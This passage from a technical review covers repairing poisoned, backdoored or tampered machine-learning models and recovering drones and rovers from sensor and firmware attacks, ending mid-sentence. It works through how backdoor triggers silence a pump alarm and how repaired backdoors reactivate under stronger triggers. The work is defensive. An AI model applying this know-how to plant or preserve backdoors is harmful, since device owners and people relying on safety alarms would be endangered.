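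The recoveries are less certain than they appear in the table, because the tests before and after retraining probably used different data. The 96% was measured on the combined records, but the 61% was probably measured on generated records alone, though the paper is inconsistent about this. The neural network's 43% would be too low for the combined records, since about 54% of them are ordinary traffic, which that network classified almost perfectly. If the retrained random forest still classified 99% of ordinary traffic correctly, it was right on about 93% of the generated records, and the share recovered falls from 92% to about 84%.

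A larger problem is that the retrained model may not work on ordinary traffic. To imitate a poisoning attack, the team trained a random forest on the combined records and tested it on ordinary traffic alone, where it scored only 65%. Its training time matches the retrained model's to the second, so it appears to be the same model. But a model that is right on 65% of ordinary traffic can score at most about 81% on the combined records, even if it gets every generated record right. The team may have labelled the generated records differently in the two tests. If not, the 65% and the 96% can't both be correct.

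Sheikh and colleagues accept that this kind of retraining works best when the defender knows all the possible altered samples, and worst on unforeseen ones. Two experiments in the industrial review illustrate how much the results depend on the choice of samples and the strength of the attack. In the first, a saliency attack lowered the accuracy of an Android malware detector from 98.3% to 71.0%. Retraining on randomly chosen attacked samples raised it to 80.7%, recovering 35% of the lost accuracy, while retraining on samples chosen by a learned rule raised it to 86.1%, recovering 55%. The model began to overfit when attacked samples made up more than 65% of the training data.

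The other experiment used the conveyor-belt images on which PGD had reduced a classifier's accuracy from 97% to 0%. A redesigned classifier, fine-tuned on attacked images, reached 50% accuracy under the same attack. Its accuracy was 27% when the attacker could change each pixel twice as much.

### Rolling back to an earlier version

Poisoning and tampering leave the fault in the weights, and the owner has several ways to get it out.

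| Method | What the owner needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A saved version that predates the attack | Loses whatever the model has learned since |
| Full retraining | The training data, with the poison identified | Expensive, and any poison left in the data works again |
| Fine-tuning | Clean data that resemble real use | May leave a backdoor untouched |
| Pruning | Clean data that show which parts of the model are idle | May miss a backdoor that shares parts with normal behaviour |
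| Unlearning | A list of the poisoned records | Approximate methods may leave the damage in place |

Rollback works well for tampering because the manufacturer can reinstall the approved file. Poisoning is harder to roll back. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that in federated learning, the round in which the attack began is unknown to the server, so it may be unclear which saved model is clean.

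A good test can narrow down when the model was compromised. Suppose the pump's manufacturer has kept 12 monthly versions and knows that the latest is bad. If it also has trusted recordings of worn bearings, it can test a version from the middle of the year, then keep halving the range until it finds the first bad version, which takes at most four tests. For a backdoor, the recordings would have to include the trigger, since every version would pass without it.

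A rollback also leaves the poisoned readings in the archive, so the fault comes back if the manufacturer retrains the model on the same data.

### Tracing the poison

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to trace a deployed model's mistake on a given input back to the poisoned training records that caused it. The method groups similar training records, estimates whether the model would still make the mistake without a given group, and rules out the groups that did not contribute. After several rounds, only the records responsible for the mistake should remain.

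The earlier label-flipping example is small enough to work through by hand. Four false labels had raised the pump's alarm threshold from 5 to about 5.9, so a worn bearing at 5.5 went unnoticed. Leaving out those four recordings and recalculating brings the threshold back to 5, and the alarm sounds for that bearing. Leaving out the six correctly labelled recordings of worn bearings instead would not correct the mistake, so the four false labels must have caused it.

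*Delta-Influence* (2024) traces a model's mistake back to the training records behind it using influence functions, which estimate how much each record contributed to a particular output. Tracing requires the owner to have kept both the training data and the input the model got wrong, and many devices store neither. It also can't begin until someone notices a mistake caused by the attack.

Some attacks require a more complete search than others. If the pump's owner finds only two of the four false labels, removes them and retrains, the threshold falls to 5.5, which reverses a little over 40% of the shift. With a backdoor, removing half of the poisoned data may achieve nothing. In the pump's backdoored model, for example, a single remaining recording with the tone and the false label is enough to silence the alarm.

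*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel and colleagues, 2024) examines cases where the owner has identified only some of the bad data. Retraining from scratch is the gold standard for privacy requests, because the owner knows exactly which records to leave out. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that retraining fails when only some of the poison has been identified, because the poisoned records that remain put the trigger into the new model as well.

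### Fine-tuning, pruning and backdoors that return

Fine-tuning continues the training of the damaged model on data known to be clean. Cao and colleagues tested it on a federated model that reads handwritten digits. Fine-tuning needed about 1,000 clean examples to match their own method, and the error rate was much higher when the clean examples had a different mix of digits from the original training data. A company that uses federated learning to avoid collecting raw data may not have 1,000 clean examples.

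Fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor like the one in the pump model, whose score is s = v − 5 − wp. Since p is zero in every clean recording, fine-tuning on clean recordings leaves w unchanged, however long it continues, unless the training method also shrinks unused weights.

Pruning uses the same fact. The owner runs clean data through the model and removes the parts that stay idle. Here that would delete w and remove the backdoor without reducing accuracy on clean data. But the weight that the OneFlip attack alters also contributes a little to the scores of ordinary images, so the owner could easily miss it when looking for idle parts.

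A third approach is to look for the trigger. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a method by Zeng and colleagues that uses universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that misleads the model on many inputs. A backdoor's trigger has the same effect, so the owner can search for such patterns and train the model to ignore them.

A repair can weaken a backdoor without removing it. Suppose p measures how loud the tone is and a repair has lowered w from 3 to 2. A worn bearing at 8 with the original tone now scores 8 − 5 − 2 = 1, so the alarm sounds and the model passes the test. If the attacker plays the tone twice as loud, the score is 8 − 5 − 4 = −1 and the alarm stays silent. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) report this kind of weakness in real image classifiers, where backdoors often lay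 dormant after repair and a slightly altered trigger could reactivate them. Testing a repaired model with only the original trigger is therefore not enough to show that the backdoor is gone.

### Retraining only part of a model

Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces the computation needed for retraining. The owner divides the training data into shards and trains a separate small model on each one. The system combines the small models' answers, for example by majority vote. Each record affects only one small model, so the owner can remove a record by retraining only that model. The owner also saves each model at intervals during training and can restart from the last version saved before the bad record was added.

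Suppose the pump's manufacturer uses 20 equal shards. Removing one poisoned record then costs a twentieth of a full retraining. But if there are 20 poisoned records, each placed in a shard at random, the chance that a given shard escapes all of them is (19/20)<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. The expected number of shards to retrain is

20 × (1 − (19/20)<sup>20</sup>) ≈ 12.8

so the manufacturer has to retrain about 13 of the 20. With 60 poisoned records the figure is about 19, and the saving has almost gone. Poisoning experiments often use hundreds or thousands of records.

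The manufacturer could instead put all the data from one customer's pumps into the same shard. An attacker who controls a single gateway could then damage only one small model, and the other 19 would outvote it until the repair was finished. But each small model would learn from only a few sites and might do badly on pumps that run under different conditions.

SISA doesn't fit federated learning well. Cao and colleagues note that the server would have to change the whole training procedure to produce several models, and that the method becomes inefficient when malicious clients have contributed to many of them.

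### Unlearning without retraining

Approximate unlearning adjusts the trained model directly. One method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), estimates how much each weight matters for the records to be forgotten and for the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights that matter mainly for the records to be forgotten. This is much faster than retraining, but it does not guarantee that the result matches a model trained without the poisoned data.

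Several surveys recommend unlearning as a repair. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) calls it an intuitive approach because owners often identify poisoned data only after it has affected the model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues found that existing practical methods failed against several types of poisoning in both image classifiers and language models, even with generous computing time.

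Schoepf and Foster modified SSD to reduce the influence of outliers among the identified records. Their method works when only part of the poison has been identified, a case in which full retraining fails. It also does less harm to the rest of the model, lowering accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for SSD.

*MUBox* (2025), a later comparison of unlearning methods, made the task easier by assuming that the owner had found all the poisoned data. Even then, success depended on the type of attack and its settings. For example, a method called PGU maintained the model's accuracy on test images when the attacker had flipped the labels of 2,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, but not when the attacker had flipped 5,000.

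These findings are consistent with one another, because a method that removes one kind of trigger may do nothing about another. They also mean that an owner can't assume unlearning has worked. The best check is to compare the repaired model with one retrained without the poison, but an owner who has the retrained model doesn't need the repaired one. Approximate unlearning is therefore most useful as a temporary repair, or for models that are too expensive to retrain.

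An attacker can also exploit the unlearning process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit training data chosen to slow down the unlearning algorithm and later ask the company to erase it, so that each request takes far more computing time than usual. The 2024 survey of threats also lists over-unlearning, in which a malicious request removes more information from the model than it should. A manufacturer that lets customers withdraw their pumps' data would have to check that each request refers to records it used in training.

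### Rebuilding a federated model from its history

In federated learning, full retraining requires every honest client to repeat all its work. Phones and small gateways may not have the power or data allowance for that. FedRecover avoids most of this work by estimating the updates the honest clients would have sent.

The server needs to have stored the shared model and every client's update from each round of the original training. Once it has identified the malicious clients, it removes them, returns to the initial model and trains again. Here an update is a gradient, which tells the server how the client's loss changes with each weight. The server estimates client i's update in round t as

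ĝ = ḡ + H(ŵ − w̄)

where ḡ is the update that the client sent in round t of the original training, w̄ is the original model in that round, ŵ is the model now being rebuilt, and H describes how the client's gradient changes as the weights change.

Suppose the model has one weight. In one round of the original training, the weight was 3 and the client reported a gradient of 2. In the same round of the recovery, the weight is 2.2. If H is 1, the estimated gradient is 2 + 1 × (2.2 − 3) = 1.2. The server can work out H from rounds in which the client reported an exact gradient. If the client once reported a gradient of 3 at a weight of 4, and during the recovery reported 2.5 at a weight of 3.5, the gradient and the weight both fell by 0.5, so H is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

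For a model with a million weights, H would have a trillion entries, so the server never calculates it in full. Instead, it uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to approximate the product H(ŵ − w̄) from a few recent differences between the two models. Cao and colleagues used only the last two.

Small errors in these estimates can build up, so the server sometimes requests exact updates from the clients. In the experiments, it did this in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five rounds. It also did so whenever an estimate was unusually large. Over 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule comes to 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 rounds of exact updates, which saves each client 88.9% of the work. The measured savings in one backdoor test were between 88.5% and 88.9%, so unusually large estimates were rare.

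In the digit-reading test with 40 malicious clients out of 100, the backdoor had worked every time. FedRecover reduced its success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary digits. Retraining from scratch gave the same two figures. When the server reused the honest clients' old updates without adjusting them, the rebuilt model was hardly better than random guessing, because those updates had been computed for a different model.

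Clients could also reduce communication by doing more work in each round of a full retraining. With 50 batches of data per round, this needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much computation, which makes it a poor choice for battery-powered devices.

Cao and colleagues also proved a limit on the accumulated error. If M is the largest error in any estimate, η the learning rate and μ a measure of how sharply the loss curves, the distance between the rebuilt model and a fully retrained one ends up no greater than

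ηM ÷ (1 − √(1 − ημ))

The proof assumes that the server has found every malicious client, that it averages the updates, and that the loss function has a single minimum. Neural networks don't meet the last condition, so the evidence in their case is experimental.

FedRecover also depends on a detector to identify the malicious clients. Any that it misses can attack again whenever the server asks for exact updates. In most tests with missed clients, the rebuilt models were still about as accurate as fully retrained ones, except under plain averaging when the detector missed at least 40% of the malicious clients. But the researchers chose the detection rates for these tests themselves, and they did not test attacks designed to defeat training, detection and recovery together, which they left to later work. PoisonedFL evaded a detector built specifically to catch it, which suggests that such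 attacks are realistic.

The stored history took up at most 200 GB in the experiments. For a million clients that each join 100 rounds, Cao and colleagues estimate about 100 TB for a small image model, or roughly 1 MB per client per round. At that rate, a manufacturer training on 50 gateways for 2,000 rounds would need about 100 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. Keeping the history also creates a privacy risk, because someone who breaks into the server after training could steal updates that the server would otherwise have deleted.

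The experiments' closest link to connected devices was a dataset of phone-sensor readings from 30 people. The team didn't test the recovery on actual phones, where clients drop out and may no longer have the data they trained on.

### Restoring flipped weights

When an attacker changes a model's weights in memory, the owner can reload the model file. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) describes a faster repair that lets the model keep running. It divides the weights into groups and stores a two-bit signature for each group in protected memory. While the model runs, the device recalculates the signatures. If one no longer matches its stored value, the device sets every weight in that group to zero.

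Setting a corrupted group of weights to zero usually leaves them wrong, but much less harmful. For example, a group with the 8-bit weights 5, −3, 7 and 2, each multiplying an input of 10, contributes 110 to the output. If an attacker flips the first bit of the 5, it becomes −123 and the contribution falls to −1,170. Zeroing the group makes the contribution 0, which is wrong by 110 instead of 1,280. The rest of the model can often make up for an error of that size, and in the developers' tests most of the lost accuracy returned.

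The repair loses a little accuracy each time, so the device should still reload the original weights when it can. Reloading isn't always a permanent fix either, because a OneFlip attacker who can still run code on the device could flip the same bit again. Loading the model into a different part of memory would at least force the attacker to find another suitable cell.

RADAR is meant for bit flips after deployment. Like a checksum, its signatures can't reveal earlier poisoning.

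### Replacing a stolen model

The owner of a model cannot retrieve a stolen copy but can make it less useful for attacking the original. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the leaked model with a new version that does the same job in a slightly different way. The owner trains each version with extra, secret data so that its decision boundaries differ from the others'.

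An attacker who develops altered inputs on the leaked version of a model tends to fit them closely to that version. The owner still has the leaked version and can run each incoming input through both it and the new one. If an input pushes the leaked version towards a wrong answer much more strongly than it pushes the new one, it is probably an attack, and the system rejects it. An ordinary input should affect both versions in about the same way.

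Retraining on the same data would be less effective, because two models that learn from the same examples often make similar mistakes. This is also why attacks developed on a substitute model can work on the original.

Each further theft gives the attacker another version to combine with the earlier ones, so the owner can't repeat the process indefinitely. This limit matters most for devices sold to customers. A cloud service can install a new version where the attacker can't read it, but the pump's manufacturer has to send the new version to every gateway, including the one the attacker opened. Unless the manufacturer also closes the route through which the first model leaked, the replacement will protect the pumps only until the attacker copies it too. The gateways would also have to run two models for every reading, and some may be too slow for that.

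## Experiments in recovering devices and physical processes

Repairing a model can take hours or days, while the process that depends on it keeps running. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) describes a test in which a small ground rover received false gyroscope readings while driving in a straight line. Without protection, it hit an obstacle five seconds later. In such cases, something has to restore control long before anyone can retrain a model or reinstall a device's software.

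Most of the experiments below test drones and rovers under false data injection. The controller then needs another way to work out where the vehicle is.

### Predicting the state from a checkpoint

One substitute for a sensor is an equation that predicts what the sensor should measure. Let x(t) be the state of the process at time t, such as the water level in a tank, and let u(t) be the controller's command, such as a pump setting. Over short steps, many processes roughly follow

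x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

where A describes how the state develops by itself and B how the command changes it. If the state consists of several measurements, x and u are lists of numbers, and A and B are matrices.

While the sensors are working, the system regularly saves the state and records every command. After an alarm, it returns to a checkpoint, a state saved before the attack, and applies the equation once for each time step since that checkpoint. This gives an estimate of the current state, which the controller uses in place of the sensor reading. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) calls this roll-forward recovery. All the values in a checkpoint must come from the same moment, and the system replaces only the values that the attack affected.

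The simplest version assumes that the dynamics are known and the noise is negligible, as the survey *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) points out. In practice, the equation misses a little of each step's change. If it misses the same amount w every time, the error e in the estimate follows

e(t + 1) = Ae(t) + w

When A is 1, as for a tank that fills and empties, the error after n steps is nw. When A is 0.9, as it might be in a room that loses heat to the outside, the error levels off at 10w. When A is above 1, as for a drone that has begun to tip over, each step amplifies the error and the estimate soon becomes useless.

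Suppose a tank has a base of 1 m², and water flows in 0.001 m³ per second faster than the equation assumes. The error in the estimated level grows by 1 mm per second, or 6 cm per minute. If the water can rise 30 cm above its target before it overflows, the controller can rely on the estimate for five minutes. The display would look normal throughout, because the controller keeps the estimated level on target while the real level rises.

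The five minutes start at the last sound checkpoint, so if that checkpoint is two minutes old when the alarm sounds, the estimate is already 12 cm out and three minutes remain. A second sensor can extend the time considerably. For example, a working flow meter that reduced the inflow error to a tenth would allow 50 minutes. An operator can also reset the error almost to zero by looking into the tank and entering the true level.

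*Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations* (2020) presents a method for calculating commands that bring a system to a target without passing through unsafe states. The method approximates the system with a linear equation, and the commands are guaranteed to work if the real system differs from that equation by no more than a chosen bound. The paper reports tests on five system models with altered, delayed and replayed sensor readings.

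When A and B are unknown, a neural network can learn to predict the state from past data. *Recovery-by-Learning* does this and also uses the overlap between different kinds of sensor, such as the effect of a vehicle's speed on several of them. The prediction depends on the quality of the recorded data, so an attacker who has poisoned that data may also have damaged the system's ability to recover.

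### Backups for a vehicle's sensors

*Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) gives each physical sensor a software backup. A model predicts the sensor's measurements as the vehicle moves, and the prediction replaces the real reading when the sensor is under attack.

*PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) backs up the controller instead. An ordinary controller reacts to the difference between where the vehicle should be and where it appears to be, so a false reading can make it overcorrect. The researchers trained a second controller that runs alongside the main one and takes over during an attack. They tested it on six vehicles, three of them real, and the vehicles completed their missions in 83% of attacks.

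Both methods become much less effective when the attacker reaches several kinds of sensor at once. Checkpoint methods work better, but earlier ones stopped using every sensor after an alarm, including those that still worked. In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) attacked a drone's GPS and accelerometer during take-off, and one of these earlier methods made it climb to 18 metres instead of 10. After a second attack during landing, the drone touched down 15 metres from its destination.

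Their own system, DeLorean, first identifies the sensors under attack. It compares successive estimates of the vehicle's position, speed and orientation, and flags a sensor only if two changes in a row are unusually large, because a gust of wind could cause a single large change. In simulation, this identified the attacked sensors in 95% of cases, compared with 62.5% for the best of three simpler methods. DeLorean then predicts the missing values from a checkpoint and continues to use the other sensors. In a mission like the one above, it kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its path during the first attack and landed it at the destination.

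The table shows the share of simulated missions that ended within 10 metres of the destination. The checkpoint method ignores all sensors, and the last column gives the extra mission time with DeLorean.

| Kinds of sensor attacked | Software sensors | PID-Piper | Checkpoint method | DeLorean | DeLorean's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% | 3.7% |
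| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% | 12.6% |

The checkpoint method delayed missions by 12% to 15%, regardless of how many sensors the team attacked. When all five kinds of sensor are under attack, DeLorean has no working sensors left, so it gives the same results as the checkpoint method.

On four real vehicles, DeLorean succeeded in 92.5% of missions on average, with no crashes. The failed missions ended an average of 15.6 metres from the target. Dash and colleagues had no equipment for interfering with sensors from outside, so they added false values to the readings in software. The tests therefore don't measure how easily an attacker could produce false readings with a transmitter or a loudspeaker.

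DeLorean also needs a checkpoint from before the attack, which is hard to obtain if the attack begins gradually. It records the vehicle's state in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle, because its detector could take 15 to 18 seconds to notice a slow attack on GPS. After an alarm, it discards the current window and uses the previous one.

A long window doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attack can begin near the end of one window and go undetected until the next. In one test, a slowly growing attack began at 10 seconds and the detector flagged it at 25 seconds. The saved states were already wrong, but the drone was only 3.28 metres off course and DeLorean still recovered it. Going back one more window would give a cleaner starting point, but the prediction would then have more time to drift.

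### Recovery with obstacles nearby

The DeLorean tests had no obstacles in the vehicle's path. SpecGuard, from the same laboratory at the University of British Columbia, adds rules that a vehicle must follow during recovery, such as staying above a minimum altitude, inside a permitted area and at least 5 metres from obstacles. It learns to steer by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how closely the vehicle follows each rule, so it can learn to turn away before the vehicle gets too near an obstacle. A reward based only on whether the vehicle obeyed each rule led to violations in about 25% of cases, even without an attack.

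Dash and colleagues compared SpecGuard with five earlier methods, including software sensors, PID-Piper and DeLorean. The simulated missions took place in settings such as suburbs, parks and streets of high-rise buildings. SpecGuard recovered the vehicle in 92.1% of obvious attacks and 90.4% of stealthy ones, while DeLorean recovered it in about 46% and 43%.

In its own tests, DeLorean recovered every mission when the attacker reached only one kind of sensor. The attacker had the same limit in the later tests, but a mission had to end within 5 metres of its destination instead of 10, and the vehicle could hit something. Of DeLorean's failures, 81% involved a collision, while SpecGuard had no collisions. A published recovery rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a vehicle will recover in different surroundings. All of these comparisons also come from a laboratory testing its own methods.

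In these surroundings, recovery often failed even when the state was estimated correctly. Only 45.8% of missions recovered when the team replaced SpecGuard's learned controller with the vehicle's original one and gave it the estimated state. The 2024 survey calls this shallow recovery because it changes only the sensor readings, whereas deep recovery also uses a dedicated controller. SpecGuard's controller did about as badly when the team trained it without the state estimates.

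SpecGuard can run all the time or only after an alarm. The version that waits for an alarm returned the vehicle to a safe state three times as fast and took about five hours to train instead of 20. However, it depends on a separate detector, so it won't start recovery if the detector misses an attack.

The team also ran 20 missions on each of two real vehicles:

| Vehicle | Missions recovered | Mission delay | Extra processor time |
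|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 90% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Rover | 100% | 5.9% | 13.7% |

With so few missions, the true success rates could be as low as about 68% for the drone and 83% for the rover.

In simulation, an attacker who compromised both the GPS and gyroscope caused 24% of the intended rule violations, compared with 13.5% in the main test. The study did not cover attacks on cameras or laser scanners. This omission matters for machine learning because a sticker on a road sign can make a model misinterpret the picture even when the camera is working correctly, so there is no false sensor reading to replace.

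### Replacing compromised code during a mission

An attacker can also take over the software that flies the vehicle. Much of this software is written in C or C++, where a programming mistake can let an overlong message overwrite nearby memory, which an attacker can use to redirect the program. Standard defences detect the redirection and stop the program, but this would make a drone fall.

Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Chameleon*, replace the compromised part of the program with a neural network that has learned to do the same job. Before the vehicle goes into use, their system works in four steps:

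1. It divides the firmware into compartments, groups of functions that carry out one task, such as updating the altitude.
2. It finds the variables that enter and leave each compartment.
3. It records these variables during normal missions, ten times a second.
4. It trains one network per compartment to predict the next outputs from a sequence of past inputs.

When a monitor detects an attack in flight, Chameleon disables the affected compartment and sends its inputs to the network, which passes its outputs to the rest of the program. The network takes a fixed number of values and performs arithmetic on them, so the overlong message that compromised the original code is unlikely to work again.

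The firmware had 12 to 26 compartments, depending on the vehicle. The networks averaged 212 to 222 KB each, and a complete set needed at most 5.5 MB. The training data came from more than 100 missions per vehicle. The networks achieved an average R² of 0.96, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. On a difficult mission with a sudden change from steady flight to manoeuvring, the average error in predicted speed rose from about 0.2 to 0.58 metres per second.

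Salehi and Pattabiraman then tested five simulated missions in which an attacker exploited a memory flaw and inserted false data. They flew each mission five times and averaged the distance from the destination:

| Protection | Average distance from destination | Range across the five missions |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 7.8 m | 5.1–9.6 m |
| Gecko | 48.2 m | 29.2–69.3 m |
| None | 271 m | 26.9–380.3 m |

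Gecko, an earlier method, replaces a compromised compartment with one that returns fixed values recorded at start-up. It can also use replacements written by hand, but the team tested only the automatic version. They had to rebuild parts of it because the published code was incomplete. The unprotected vehicles would have flown on until they crashed, so the 271 metres depends on when the team forced them to land.

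Salehi and Pattabiraman counted all five missions as recovered because each average was below 10 metres. Where the average was 9.6 metres, some individual flights may well have exceeded that limit. None of the five missions would have met SpecGuard's 5-metre limit, although the two systems deal with different attacks.

A false alarm did little harm. When the team switched to a network even though there was no attack, ten simulated missions ended 5.4 metres from their destinations on average, and 8.9 metres at worst. On three real vehicles, Chameleon used 8.5% more processor time and about 9% of the on-board memory with one network active, but an attacker who compromised several compartments would force the vehicle to load several networks.

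The paper doesn't report how long the switch takes, even though the vehicle has to load the network from storage after the alarm. The five-second rover crash shows why this delay matters. For safety reasons, the team also didn't test recovery from an attack on a real vehicle.

Chameleon relies on an existing attack detector, clean training data, and hardware and privileged software that the attacker can't alter. It doesn't cover false sensor readings, memory faults caused through the hardware, or attacks that change data without redirecting the program. A Rowhammer attack on a model's weights is therefore outside its scope. The replacement networks could also be vulnerable to evasion attacks, which Salehi and Pattabiraman leave to other research.

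### Reinstalling the device's software

After a vehicle with Chameleon lands, its firmware (the built-in software that runs it) still contains the flaw. The owner needs to install a corrected version and make sure the vehicle is running it.

Secure boot controls what a device runs when it starts. Code in the chip's read-only memory checks the manufacturer's signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on. This protects a machine-learning model only if the manufacturer includes the model file in the checks. Secure boot can block altered software, but the device then won't start unless it has an unaltered copy to fall back on.

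A two-partition update provides that copy. The device runs its software from one part of its storage and writes the new version to the other. It then restarts, tests the new version, and returns to the old one if the test fails. A poisoned model starts normally, so the pump's test should include running the model on the trusted recordings of worn bearings.

Many devices also block older versions, which stops an attacker from reinstalling software with known flaws. This can also prevent a legitimate rollback. If version 7 of the pump's model turns out to be poisoned, the gateway will reject version 6 because its number is lower, so the manufacturer has to sign the old model again as version 8.

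NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, 2018) divides firmware resiliency into protection, detection and recovery. To recover, a device needs a trusted copy of its firmware and critical settings, and protected code that can reinstall them after the ordinary software has failed. The guidelines focus on firmware, so a machine learning model kept in ordinary storage gets the same protection only if the manufacturer chooses to add it.

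In 2021, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published an update architecture for small devices from its Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) working group. Each update has a signed manifest that specifies which devices the update is for, where to find the files and what their hashes should be. The device checks the manifest and files itself, so it can safely receive them through a gateway that an attacker controls, though the attacker could still block the update. A manifest can also list several components, which would let the pump's manufacturer replace a 300 KB model without resending the whole firmware.

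The owner can use remote attestation to check whether an update worked. The owner's server sends the device a random number. Protected hardware on the device signs this number together with hashes of the installed software, and the server compares the hashes with approved values. The random number keeps an attacker from replaying an answer recorded while the device was healthy. Attestation can confirm a repair or show that one is needed, but it doesn't change anything on the device. If the device calculates the hashes only at start-up, attestation will miss a OneFlip attack.

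### Devices that ignore the owner

Remote updates are of little use if an attacker controls the device and makes it ignore update commands. Sending a technician to each of 10,000 gateways instead could take months. CIDER, a 2019 design by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, lets the owner's server force a device to restart and install software the owner chooses.

The recovery method relies on a timer that ordinary software on the device can't stop. A server regularly sends a signed message, or ticket, that postpones the timer. If the server withholds the ticket, the timer runs out and the device restarts. Protected code then contacts the server and installs the required software version before anything the attacker has installed can run. If the attacker blocks the network, no new tickets arrive and the device restarts anyway.

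Lazarus, a 2020 design, recovers small microcontrollers in a similar way. It keeps the trusted code in a part of the chip that other software can't reach, so the manufacturer doesn't need to add a separate security chip.

The owner has to choose how long each ticket lasts. With one-hour tickets, an attacker could keep control of a gateway for about an hour after the owner decided to recover it. But a two-hour network failure would restart every healthy gateway, and none could get a new ticket until the connection returned. Longer tickets reduce that risk but give the attacker more time.

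A forced restart also interrupts the physical process. Suppose the tank's controller needs eight minutes to restart and install new software. Its level estimate is safe for only five minutes, and there may be no controller to use the estimate during the restart. The operator should first close the inlet valve or switch to manual control. A flying drone can't wait for a restart, so its owner has to keep it under control with a method such as Chameleon and reinstall the software after it lands.

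### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that a model came from the manufacturer and that nobody has changed it since. Like a checksum, it can't reveal poisoned training data, so secure boot and attestation both accept a model that an attacker poisoned before the manufacturer signed it.

These safeguards may even keep the fault in place. If an engineer replaces the poisoned model on one gateway with a clean but unsigned one, secure boot will reject the replacement and an automatic recovery system will reinstall the poisoned version.

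The manufacturer could also sign a record of the training data and code used for each version. If it later found that one customer's readings were forged in March, it could use the record to find every model trained on them. Someone would still need another way to detect the poisoning, because the record wouldn't show that the readings were forged.

### Devices that are offline, small or unsupported

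A device without a network connection can still check an update's signature, so a technician can bring the update on a memory stick. But the device can't receive notice between visits that the manufacturer has withdrawn a version. It also can't renew a CIDER ticket unless someone nearby supplies one.

Small devices may not have room for two copies of their software. Suppose a vibration sensor on a pump has 1,000 KB of storage, and its firmware and model take up 300 KB each. Two copies of both would need 1,200 KB, but two copies of the firmware and one of the model would need only 900 KB. If the model failed its check, the sensor could use a fixed vibration threshold until it had downloaded a new one. Recovery would then depend on the network, but the pump would still have a basic alarm.

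Devices that the manufacturer no longer supports are the hardest to recover. A factory reset removes the attacker's software but restores the original firmware with its known flaws, so the same attack may succeed again within minutes of reconnecting. If the device uses secure boot, the owner can't install a repair from anyone else, because only the manufacturer can sign it. The manufacturer could release a final version that lets owners install their own software, but an attacker might be able to install software the same way. Otherwise, the owner can keep the device off the network, stop using its model to control anything, or replace the device.

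## Published response procedures and documented recoveries

An organisation recovering a damaged model can use several official and industry guides. These give broadly the same order of work: save the evidence, limit the harm, remove the cause, restore the system and watch it closely afterwards. They contain much less guidance on repairing a poisoned model, and the most detailed procedure is for chatbots and AI agents rather than fault detectors.

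### What the guides cover

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, is the third revision of NIST's Special Publication 800-61, the main US guide to incident response. NIST finalised it on 3 April 2025 and aligned it with the six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover (NIST, 2025). It replaces the previous revision's procedure with outcomes that an organisation should achieve. It therefore suits almost any system, but a factory still has to work out for itself how to restore a machine-learning model.

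NIST's report on adversarial machine learning (2025) gives researchers and engineers a common vocabulary for attacks and defences, and covers the limits of some existing defences. An engineer could use it to identify an attack and look up possible repairs, but it isn't a response procedure.

NIST is also planning guidance specifically for AI incidents. At a workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon asked whether existing guidance is sufficient and whether AI incidents differ from other incidents (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). They proposed one workstream on attacks against AI and another on harm from misuse or malfunction. The first would update cybersecurity practice for incidents such as data poisoning, model theft and compromised edge devices.

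Their working definition of an attack on AI comes from a playbook on voluntary information sharing that CISA published in January 2025. The playbook can help an organisation decide whom to tell about an attack, but not how to repair the model.

For factories, the most relevant guide is the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, which is also voluntary. Besides the manual fallback described earlier, CISA and its partners recommend that operators:

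- list every AI component and everything that depends on it
- log the inputs and outputs of these components
- record a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore from a backup
- set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to a system without AI.

The agencies also want contracts with suppliers to specify when the operator can switch off an AI feature. They tell operators to add steps for attacks on AI to their response plans, but leave the details to the operators.

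### CoSAI's procedure and its poisoning playbook

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project hosted by the standards organisation OASIS Open, provides more detail in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The cover is dated 27 October 2025, but an approval line inside gives the year as 2026, which must be a misprint.

The framework includes sample playbooks, and one of them is for poisoned training data. It is a file in CACAO, a standard format that lets security software carry out a series of steps automatically. The playbook has two:

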